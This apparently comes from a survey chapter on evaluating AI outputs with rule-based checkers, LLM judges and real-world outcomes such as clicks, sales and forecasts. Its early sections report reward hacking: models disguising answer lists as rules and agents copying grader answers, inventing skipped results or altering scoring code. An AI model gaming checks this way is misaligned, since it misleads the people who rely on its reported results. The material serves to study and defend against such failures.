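Persuasive writing can't change the result of a rule-based check, though the check can still be gamed in other ways. A checker that compares 0.5 with 1/2 doesn't use the reasoning above the answer, so it doesn't matter whether that reasoning sounds confident, learned or polite. An LLM judge reads all of the reasoning and might give a higher score because of how it sounds.

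Rule-based checks can be gamed without persuasion. Reward hacking only requires an output that meets the criterion without achieving the goal, and such outputs exist whenever the check tests for a sign of success that can occur without success.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states whether each train goes east or west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the model's rule to the trains and tests whether it gives the right directions. It doesn't compare the rule with a reference because there are many ways to write the same rule.

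A model can pass this check without finding any rule, by answering that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on. To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues added a second check that renames the trains and cars and applies the model's answer again. Renaming makes an answer that relies on the original names fail without affecting a rule about red cars.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, an open model, often gave answers that passed the first check and failed the second. Some of these answers simply wrote out the list, and others disguised it as a rule. Of the 498 such answers, 458 were to puzzles in the harder half of the difficulty levels. The number also rose with reasoning effort, with GPT-5-mini producing none at its low setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not been through RLVR, produced none.

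Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that training was the cause. The researchers got better evidence in a separate experiment by training two copies of the same base model in the same way, except that one was rewarded by the original check and the other by the check with renamed trains. In the first copy, a gap between the two checks' scores opened midway through training and kept growing, while in the second it stayed near zero. The study covers only one type of puzzle, but it shows that a model can learn to cheat when its reward comes from a fixed program, even though such a program can't be persuaded.

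A test that searches source code for expected patterns but never runs it can pass code that is wrong. *SWE-Universe* (2026), a large collection of programming tasks, describes a model-written test that the collection's screening process rejected for this reason.

However strict a proof checker is, it can still accept a proof of the wrong statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how an AI system called Aristotle solved number 124 on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version of the problem was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The checker's kernel correctly accepted that proof, since it was valid for the formal version.

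Passing a check is often weaker evidence of success when the model is an agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools such as a file system and a command line. The program that grades the agent's work may be in the same file system, along with information the agent is not supposed to use. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as analysing server logs or training a small statistical model, and recorded how often they took illegitimate shortcuts. These included copying answers from the grader's files, inventing the results of a step they had skipped, and altering the code that measured their performance.

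Misconduct rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks, which took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts, they ranged from 1.2% to 22.3%. Gupta and Joshi combine the two sets into a single range of 0% to 22.3%. Thaman identified misconduct from logs of the agents' actions. These rates are not false positive rates, because an agent that copied the right answer counts as both correct and cheating.

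Protecting the grader's files, checking intermediate steps and parsing the output more strictly prevented much of this, cutting the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

All these programs tested the wrong thing, and a program that tested the right thing would be safe. The train puzzles support this, since a better check removed the incentive to cheat. But the researchers could write that check only because they knew what the shortcut looked like. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a program that tests the right thing. No program can compute whether a refund reply explains the shop's policy clearly, so any fixed rule has to test a sign of clarity, such as short sentences.

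DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for R1 in 2025 because it expected programs to be hard to game, and the choice was early and influential. Gupta and Joshi still consider it sound, because answer checkers for maths mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which is usually less harmful in training than accepting wrong ones. Researchers have since learned that the errors are more common than the word "verifiable" implies. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. They have also found that models adapt to false negatives as well as false positives. Some models learned to put their answers in the box the checker looked for, and when researchers deliberately made a checker reject answers in English, the model began to answer in Chinese.

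## LLM judges: how they reach a verdict and how accurate they are

An LLM judge can assess things that a fixed rule can't, such as whether a refund reply explains the shop's policy correctly. Its prompt contains the output, some instructions and any background it needs. For the headphone refund, the prompt might read:

> Here are a shop's refund policy and a draft reply to a customer. Does the reply describe the policy correctly? Answer FAIL if any amount, date or condition in the reply contradicts the policy. Otherwise answer PASS. Ignore tone and length. Quote the sentence that decided your answer.
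>
> Policy: [policy text]
>
> Reply: [draft reply]

A small program then picks out the word PASS or FAIL. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run can give a different verdict.

### Ways of asking for a verdict

The prompt above scores a single output. Instead of a pass or a fail, a developer can ask for a number, say from 1 to 5. G-Eval, a method that Yan describes in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, makes such scores finer by using the probability p(s) that the model gives to each possible score s:

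$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \times p(s)$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the result is 4.4. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers ran it 20 times and averaged the scores. Yan prefers a plain pass or fail where possible, because a developer can then count how many bad outputs the judge misses.

A judge can also compare two drafts and choose the better one. According to Yan, comparisons are more stable than single scores and closer to people's opinions on subjective qualities such as tone and persuasiveness. But if both drafts promise the refund in three days, the judge will still choose one. Comparing every pair also takes many judge calls, since eight drafts make 28 pairs.

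In the third format, the judge decides whether the output matches a reference answer that someone has written in advance. An answer checker does the same job for maths, but the judge can also accept a paraphrase. For example, if the reference is "within ten working days", the judge can accept "within two weeks, not counting public holidays".

In the last format, the judge applies a rubric one item at a time. For the refund reply, the items might be whether it gives the right amount, the right number of days and the right card. The judge answers yes or no to each, and a program combines the answers, for example by counting the yeses. A developer can then see which items a reply failed, which a single score of 3 out of 5 doesn't show.

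People can answer these questions too, but not for every output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the LLM judges at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools handle millions of messages from teachers and pupils each month. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as a chatbot that gives a pupil too much of the answer, praises weak work or pretends to have feelings. The judges returned 2.5 million verdicts in one six-month period, which would take 20 people a year at a minute per verdict.

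### Known biases

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) established the use of LLMs as judges and measured several of their biases. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part chatbot questions on subjects from creative writing to maths.

The order of two answers affected which one LLM judges preferred. The researchers had one model answer the same question twice, then asked judges to compare the answers in both orders. GPT-4, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases.

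Order still matters for much newer models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of research proposals, and swapping the order changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of model calls. Averaging removes the preference for a position but may not make the judge better at telling good from bad. In *TASTE*, the models with the largest shifts tended to be the least accurate even after averaging.

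To test for a bias towards length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. At least in this test, using a better model mostly removed the bias.

The evidence that judges favour their own answers was weaker. GPT-4's answers won about 10 percentage points more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and for Claude the difference was about 25 points. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought they had too little data to conclude that the judges were biased.

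*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance from October 2026 still warns about the effects of order and length, a preference for related models, and too much weight on grammar and formatting. The guidance also describes a halo effect, in which polished writing raises a text's scores on unrelated criteria such as accuracy. Google's remedy is to have a separate judge score each criterion. The report gives developers reason to test for these biases, but it includes no measurements of how large they are in current models.

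A judge may also ignore its instructions. The rubric in *TASTE* told judges not to focus on how well each proposal answered its question about AI safety. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, the models' written explanations suggested that the question had driven 42% of their choices, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Similarly, a judge may mark down a draft of the refund reply for being curt even though its prompt says to ignore tone.

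### Why nine judges are worth about two

Taking a majority vote among several different judges seems a natural way to deal with individual biases. If every judge is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a large enough panel will almost always be right, as the mathematician Condorcet proved for juries in 1785.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how far the result applies to language models. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "the customer returned the headphones" neither implies nor contradicts "the customer disliked the sound". A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

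The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. The judges tended to be wrong about the same questions. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent. With independent mistakes, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time.

Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes. Let k be the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Then

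$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\varphi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges gave as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same sort would hardly help, because the total approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, as the number of judges grows. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one with independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

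On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a developer can identify the best judge only by comparing each judge's answers with human labels. Without labels, a panel still protects against choosing a poor judge, since the average judge on the first set was right only about 67.5% of the time. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

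The models are no longer the newest, and people disagreed widely on a third of the questions. Kohli also got 2.0 effective votes on a quite different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, so the result is less likely to be specific to sentence pairs.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Nearly all the failures that MagicSchool's judges reported were false alarms. Rohlfs and colleagues had a second model re-examine 140,000 of them, and it disagreed with the judges on 94%. After a supplier upgraded one judge's model, the share of outputs that passed the check for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to spend time establishing that the outputs hadn't changed.

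When a judge flags a good output, the company calls this a false positive, because its judges look for failures. Under the definitions used so far, it is a false negative, so "false alarm" is a less ambiguous term here.

When failures are rare, even an accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the shop sends 100,000 replies and 50 of them misstate the refund policy. A judge catches all 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is about 1,000 replies. The person who reads the flags then finds 50 real failures among about 1,050, or about one in 21.

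The share of flags that are real is called precision. If p is the share of outputs that really fail, s the share of those failures that the judge flags, and f the share of good outputs that it flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1 - p)\,f}$$

In the example, p is 0.0005, s is 1 and f is 0.01. Catching more failures can't help, because s is already at its maximum. For half of the flags to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.0005, the same as p. If a shop improves its replies until only five in 100,000 are wrong, its judge's precision will fall, even though the judge hasn't changed.

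MagicSchool measured its judges on 2,482 invented cases, each of which went to all 21 judges. That makes 52,122 verdicts. At first the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real, a precision of 0.6%. After the company had revised the judges, they raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real, a precision of 49%. By these counts, the share of verdicts that were false alarms fell from 7.6% to 0.09%. (A note to one of the paper's tables describes 20 of the remaining false alarms as real failures, but the total of 43 is too low for that to be right.)

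The company changed its judges by choosing the model for each one separately, running many of them several times and softening most of the rubrics. With repeated runs, an output gets a flag only if every run fails it. If a judge wrongly fails a particular good reply one time in ten, three independent runs will all fail it only one time in a thousand. This reduces random false flags, but a judge that misunderstands the policy will fail the same good reply every time. Requiring every run to fail an output also means that the judge misses more real failures. If it catches a particular failure 80% of the time, three independent runs will all catch it only 51% of the time.

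The old rubrics were often checklists in which any one item could fail a response. If a rubric has ten items and the judge wrongly fails 2% of good responses on each, it will wrongly fail about 18% of them overall, assuming the errors are independent. The rubric for excessive praise, for example, failed any response with three praising phrases close together. This failed teaching responses that praised what a pupil did well in a paragraph and then corrected the rest. Under the new rubric, the judge treats the count as supporting evidence and decides whether the response as a whole is clearly excessive.

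A judge can raise fewer false alarms by flagging less, so MagicSchool also tested the judges on 570 cases it wrote to show severe, unmistakable failure. The revised judges caught all of them. Before the revision, the weakest judge had caught 73.3% of its cases. The revised judges therefore still catch the worst failures, but the test did not measure how many moderate ones they now miss, and repeated runs are most likely to disagree on moderate failures.

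Precision may be below 49% on new cases, because the company tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them. People checked all 88 of the later flags by hand, but fixed rules settled many of the 4,002 earlier ones. Neither set of flags comes from real conversations. Still, the fall from 3,978 false alarms to 45 is too large for these problems to explain.

Five other judges, which had to check a response against every instruction in a conversation, never became usable. Their best versions still flagged between 2% and 21% of the cases. Rohlfs and colleagues now think it is better to pick out the most important instructions and build a judge for each.

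### Judging research proposals

Nobody would dispute the failures in MagicSchool's second set of cases. *TASTE* tests how well judges assess the quality of AI safety research proposals, which experts often disagree about.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. A judge scores a point for each pair where it picks the proposal that researcher scored higher.

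The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed on an estimated 77%. Often no single other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate combines scores from two people. On the 50 pairs where the same other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

Baig and colleagues point out that, with so few pairs, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5 is therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, and most of the other models can't be told apart from guessing. Fable 5 did much better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. The other 18 pairs, where models paid too much attention to the question, lowered its overall score.

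Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, which came out after Fable 5, scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that progress on other tasks hasn't carried over to this one, though the margin of error is too large to establish that they are worse judges than Fable 5.

The researchers' verdicts are also questionable. Before the discussions, they had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, an average of six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong doubted that a person or a model could form a considered opinion in that time. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so the test measures agreement with the experts, not whether they were right.

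### Whether judges can replace people

Zheng and colleagues also made the best-known argument for trusting LLM judges. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human expert preferred the same one of two answers 85% of the time, while two human experts did so 81% of the time. We can't expect a judge to agree with people much more than people agree with each other, so GPT-4 seems to be as good as another person, and it is far cheaper. On this view, a company could replace its human reviewers with GPT-4.

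Those two percentages support the argument only if agreement between people is a high enough standard, the result holds for other tasks, average agreement reflects performance on the cases that matter, and the agreement lasts once a pipeline starts acting on the verdicts.

Agreement between people can be a very low standard for a judge. Before discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed with each other on 53% of their preferences, so a judge choosing at random would have matched a researcher about as often as another researcher did. Their discussions showed that sometimes one of them had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. More often they disagreed about whether a technique would work or how much novelty and importance should count, so a judge that matches one researcher has reproduced only one of several opinions.

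People also change their standards as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create evaluators. A language model suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one, some as code and some as prompts for a judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. Nine professionals who work with language models tried it. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading made them reconsider the criteria, and some changed grades they had already given.

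Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The shop's manager might start with a rule that replies must apologise, then read thirty replies and decide that an apology is irritating when the shop did nothing wrong. A judge fitted to the manager's first ten grades would apply a standard the manager no longer holds. The study is small and used a single task, but it gives a reason to have people continue grading some outputs after the judge is in place.

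A judge that is as accurate as one reviewer may still be a poor replacement for a team of reviewers, even if the company runs nine judges. Different people make different mistakes, so asking several of them helps. On the sentence pairs, Kohli's figure was 5.79 effective votes for the human annotators and 2.18 for the panel of models.

How well a judge agrees with experts also depends on the task. GPT-4 matched human experts on general questions to chatbots, but Fable 5, a far stronger model, fell well short of them on research proposals. *IDEAlign* reports an intermediate result from education, where the task was to rate how similar two ideas are. An LLM judge came 11% to 18% closer to the experts than the paper's other automatic methods, but still didn't match the experts. Developers therefore need to measure a judge's agreement with experts on their own task before relying on it.

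A judge can have a high average agreement rate and still do poorly on difficult cases. Zheng and colleagues' 85% leaves out ties and the comparisons in which GPT-4 gave a different verdict when the order of the answers changed. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement was nearly 100% when one of the two chatbots was much better, and about 70% when they were close. Developers choosing between two versions of a prompt are usually comparing systems that are close.

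Averages are even less informative when most outputs are good. Suppose a person reads 100 refund replies and fails five of them, while a judge passes all 100. They agree on 95%, yet the judge has found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that would arise by chance if each evaluator kept its own pass rate:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

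Here both are 0.95, so kappa is 0. Google's guidance recommends measures of this kind for the same reason. In an early test that Yan describes, GPT-3.5 showed this pattern when judging whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. It recognised more than 95% of the consistent summaries but only 30% to 60% of the inconsistent ones.

Stronger models don't necessarily make judging easier, because the outputs to be judged improve as well. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, working without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

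Agreement on a fixed set of texts supports using a judge to measure quality, but not necessarily to train a model. A judge with a slight bias toward long replies can still rank two pipelines correctly if their replies are about equally long. If a company trains a model on that judge's scores, the replies may grow longer, and the earlier agreement figure would then not apply to them. The chatbots in Zheng and colleagues' study had not been trained to get high ratings from GPT-4, so the study's agreement figures don't cover this case.

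## Real-world outcomes: how events become a feedback signal

A real-world outcome doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but a single event is weak evidence about the text that came before it. A customer who writes back after getting a reply about a refund may be doing so because their bank is slow, and one who stays silent may have given up. To get a usable signal, a developer has to show the output to someone, log what follows, decide which events to credit to the output, compare them with what would have happened otherwise, and turn the difference into a score.

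### From an event to a score

Suppose the shop has a new version of its refund reply and wants to know whether fewer customers write back after reading it. It has to send the new version to some real customers, then log which version each customer received and whether they reopened the ticket.

The log will miss some events. The ticket system doesn't record phone calls, so a reply that leads customers to call would look like a success.

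Crediting events to the text is called attribution, and it usually involves a time limit. If the shop counts only tickets reopened within seven days, it misses customers who wait the full ten working days before complaining that no money came. A longer limit would include them, but also more people writing about something else.

Attribution is harder when people also affect the result. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that ranks sales leads (possible buyers) for a Chinese carmaker. Whether a lead buys a car depends on both the lead's interest and the salesperson's effort, and the sales records don't separate the two.

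The comparison is difficult because each customer gets only one reply. If 18% of customers who get the new version's reply reopen their tickets, the shop needs to know what percentage of that whole group would have reopened them after the old version's reply. Nobody can observe that, so the shop has to use a similar group of customers who got the old version's reply.

The difference between the groups gives a score for each version, but training a model requires scores for individual outputs. The shop could score each reply by whether its own customer wrote back, and rely on a large number of customers to average out chance variation. GRPO, however, compares a group of answers to the same question, and the shop can't send four replies to one customer. Zhang's system instead uses a batch of different leads as the group for comparison.

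### Why random assignment matters

Suppose the new reply is better for everyone. Among calm customers, 10% reopen the ticket after the old reply and 5% after the new one. Among angry customers, the figures are 40% and 30%. The support staff like the new reply and save it mostly for angry customers:

| | Old reply: sent | Old reply: reopened | New reply: sent | New reply: reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
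| Calm customers | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Angry customers | 100 | 40 (40%) | 900 | 270 (30%) |
| All customers | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 1,000 | 275 (27.5%) |

The better reply appears twice as bad because it went to customers who were likely to write back anyway. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A pipeline that learned from these totals would go back to the old reply.

If the shop instead chose each customer's reply by a coin toss, each version would go to about 500 calm and 500 angry customers. The old reply would then have a reopening rate of 25% and the new one 17.5%, correctly showing that the new reply is better. The shop could also have compared calm customers only with other calm customers, but it would have needed a record of their moods. Random assignment tends to balance the groups even on traits that nobody recorded.

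A test can include random assignment and still compare different kinds of people. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give the example of a landscaper who tests two online ads, one about beautiful gardens and one about saving water. The platform randomly divides users into two groups, one for each ad, but its targeting algorithm then chooses which users in each group see the ad. The water-saving ad may go mostly to nature lovers, who might have responded to any ad from this landscaper. The platform reports only totals, so the landscaper can't separate the effect of the ad from the effect of its audience.

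This is common on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) compared the audiences within each of 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics. In 22% of the comparisons, the averages differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. The share was only 0.16% in 3,204 "lift tests", which compare people who may see an ad with people who can't. In a lift test, the platform selects viewers in the same way for both groups, then removes the ad at the last moment for the control group.

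Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, argue that the imbalance in A/B tests is intentional, because advertisers want to know how each ad will perform with the targeting switched on. That is reasonable for an advertiser choosing between two campaigns, but a pipeline that learns to write from such results will attribute the audience's effect to the text. Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by matching all the settings and limiting the algorithm's choices, though only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest conditions.

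### Clicks, visits and sales

Some outcomes are immediate reactions, such as a click or a thumbs-up. Others are later behaviour, such as reopening a ticket or booking a visit to a flat. A third type is the final result, such as a sale, a signed lease or a customer who is still buying a year later. Final results are usually closest to what the company wants, but they are the hardest to learn from.

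One reason is delay. Zhang's system waits 30 days to see whether a lead buys, so it can update its model only about once a month, and conditions may have changed by then. Around Chinese New Year, for example, the number of leads shifts by 40% to 60%, and many of the extra ones are only browsing. The system can't learn from their outcomes until after the holiday.

Final results are also rare. Only about 1.5% of the carmaker's leads convert within 30 days, and the training program processes them in batches of 64. If the batches are drawn at random, about 38% contain no buyer, so every lead in those batches gets the same reward of zero.

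Finally, the text may have little influence on the result. A reply about a refund can't make the bank process it faster. If about 20 customers in 100 write back whatever the reply says, and a better reply stops only one more from writing, most of the logged events are unrelated to the wording. Random assignment stops these other causes from favouring one version, but they still make a small improvement hard to detect without a very large number of customers.

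Companies therefore often train on an earlier event that happens more often, and use it as a proxy for the final result.

### Meta's ad-writing model

Jiang and colleagues used clicks in this way in their study of Facebook advertising. They describe purchases as the true goal but found them too rare to give a steady measurement.

Meta's tool takes an advertiser's text and suggests variations, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. The study's baseline was the tool's earlier model, which had learned to imitate ads rewritten by contractors and by a larger language model. The new model, AdLlama, had the same starting point but was also trained with reinforcement learning based on past clicks.

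The reward model's training data, about 7 million pairs of ads, came from an older feature that let advertisers enter several human-written texts for one ad. The researchers used only texts that people had seen at least 2,000 times. The reward model gives each text a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts which text gets the higher click rate:

$$P(\text{text 1 beats text 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

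Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. On pairs it hadn't seen in training, the reward model picked the more successful text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within a pair to the text, because the picture and the targeting settings were the same. But the older feature automatically searched for the variation that engaged audiences most instead of showing the texts at random, so two texts with identical settings may have reached different people. Braun and Schwartz's objection therefore applies to the training data, and the reward model may have learned partly about audiences.

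This doesn't undermine the final test, which randomly assigned the advertisers themselves. From 16 February to 25 April 2024, the test gave 17,217 American advertisers AdLlama and 17,632 the imitation model. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7% after adjusting for differences such as the advertisers' earlier click rates.

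The p-value was 0.0296, so if the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The study's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about 0.7% to 13%. The test is fairly good evidence that AdLlama raised the click rate, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The 6.7% also measures the effect of giving advertisers the tool, which isn't quite the same as the effect of better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more text variations but no more ads. That gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, which may account for part of the gain.

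A click shows that someone who saw the ad was interested enough to open it, or touched it by accident. It doesn't show that they bought anything or were glad they looked. It also doesn't show that the ad brought them to the shop, since they might have gone there anyway. A lift test could measure whether the ads brought people in by including a group that saw none, but this test only compared two ways of writing ads.

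### Tests that measured later results

Zhang's system was tested on car sales themselves. Its output is a ranking rather than a text. A small language model reads the sales conversations with each lead, along with 47 other pieces of information such as where the lead came from, and produces a score. The 10,000 highest-scoring leads go to the sales team each day. After 30 days, each lead earns the reward

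$$R = y \times \frac{1}{\log_2(\text{rank} + 1)} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{days}}{30}\right)$$

where y is 1 if the lead converted and 0 if not, rank is the lead's position in the system's own list, and days is the time the lead took to convert. A lead ranked first that converts on day 3 earns 0.9. If the same lead had been in 1,000th place, it would have earned about 0.09.

The ranking affects the result it is supposed to predict, because salespeople work hardest on the leads near the top. A lead may convert because the system ranked it highly, and the system is then rewarded as if it had predicted well. It's impossible to tell from the training data how often this happens, since nobody assigned the ranks at random.

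The carmaker did assign its salespeople at random. For 160 days from 26 December 2025, half of them used the system with monthly updates and half used the original model. In one province, with 120 salespeople, the updated system led to 2,142 conversions, compared with 2,046 for the original model, an increase of 4.7% (p = 0.047). In another, with 160 salespeople, it led to 2,653, compared with 2,441, an increase of 8.7% (p = 0.002).

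Zhang thinks the advantage grew as the system learned from more outcomes. In the first province, the updated system trailed by an average of 5.9% over roughly the first 70 days but led by 11.8% in May. In the second province, it led by 15.0% in May. The early figures fit this explanation less well. In the second province, the updated system was already 12.5% ahead in January, when the 30-day wait had barely ended for the first leads in the test. Unless the company had updated the model on earlier sales, both groups were using the same model for most of that month, and the gap came from something else, such as differences between the salespeople. Without January, the increase in that province is still 8.1%.

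A property search test in spring 2026 measured both an immediate reaction and a later one. QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing marketplace, has an assistant that lets people describe the home they want in ordinary language. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane, Cunha and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a language model that scores each home found by the existing search and puts the best matches first. The assistant then shows the top five.

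From 7 April to 8 May, the company randomly gave half of the users the new order and half the old one. The new order raised the click rate by 5.3% and visits booked through the assistant by 4.8%, and both increases were statistically significant.

Judging by the visits, the extra clicks probably reflected better matches, because booking a visit takes more commitment than clicking. If the model had only moved homes with attractive photographs to the top, people might have clicked more without wanting to see the homes in person. However, a visit does not always lead to a signed lease.

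The test also took account of a cost that no score for the list alone would include. The extra model made responses 4.2 seconds slower on average, and the users who got the better order also had to wait for it. The higher click and visit rates are what remained after any annoyance. (Running costs rose by about 7%, which the users' behaviour doesn't reflect.)

### Forecasts: events the text can't influence

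A forecast about an election doesn't normally change who wins, so a training program can learn from the result without a comparison group. It can also score several forecasts of the same election against that result, as GRPO requires. It can train on past events instead of waiting for new ones, as long as the model doesn't already know what happened.

By the definitions used so far, scoring a forecast is a rule-based check, because the event being forecast doesn't result from anyone using the text. A fixed formula compares the forecast with a reference answer, but the answer is what happened, not something a person wrote in advance.

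A common formula for scoring forecasts is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by reporting the probability they believe.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles, using a related scoring formula as the reward. A second language model determined each outcome from later news. It could make mistakes, but it wasn't shown the forecasts, so their persuasiveness couldn't affect its judgments. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247, barely better than always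 answering 50%, to 0.179. A model about seven times as large, without this training, scored 0.211. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also generates training questions from daily news, but they require answers in words instead of a choice between set outcomes.

If the model can search the web, it may find the answer to a question about the past. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search before forecasting, using 2,113 questions from the betting site Polymarket. They blocked betting sites, removed pages dated after the forecast, and had another language model check what remained for hints of the result.

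Their trained model scored 0.254 on new questions, narrowly beating Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those that bettors considered nearly settled. Even so, the betting prices, which the models couldn't see, scored 0.189. Training did reduce the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened, from 0.185 to 0.128.

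One event can also provide several training examples. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each event on several dates, using only the news available by then. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training on these tasks improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2 and handles questions with several possible answers. Training with one date per event reached only 0.668.

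Ye and colleagues also found that part of the GRPO formula is harmful here. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are all close to 80%. A slightly higher forecast gains a little if the event happens and loses about four times as much if it doesn't. Since the event is four times as likely to happen as not, the gains and losses balance, and 80% remains the best forecast.

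GRPO, however, divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which is also about four times as large when the event doesn't happen. After the division, the gain and the loss are the same size, but the gain comes up more often, so training pushes the forecasts above 80% and towards certainty. Ye and colleagues removed the division and kept the comparison with the group's average. In their tests, keeping the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right.

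The same approach can work for texts about people. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at the job site LinkedIn to summarise what each member is looking for. Another model read the summary and predicted whether the member had applied for a particular job, and the reward depended on whether the prediction matched the site's records. Because the member had made that decision before the summary was written, the training program could score four summaries against it.

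LinkedIn could use those records to test whether a summary described a member well, but not whether it would improve the job search. To test that, it had to use the summaries in its live search, where a two-week A/B test found 1.48% more clicks per job shown and 1.2% more applications.

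## What happens when a pipeline is optimised against an imperfect evaluator

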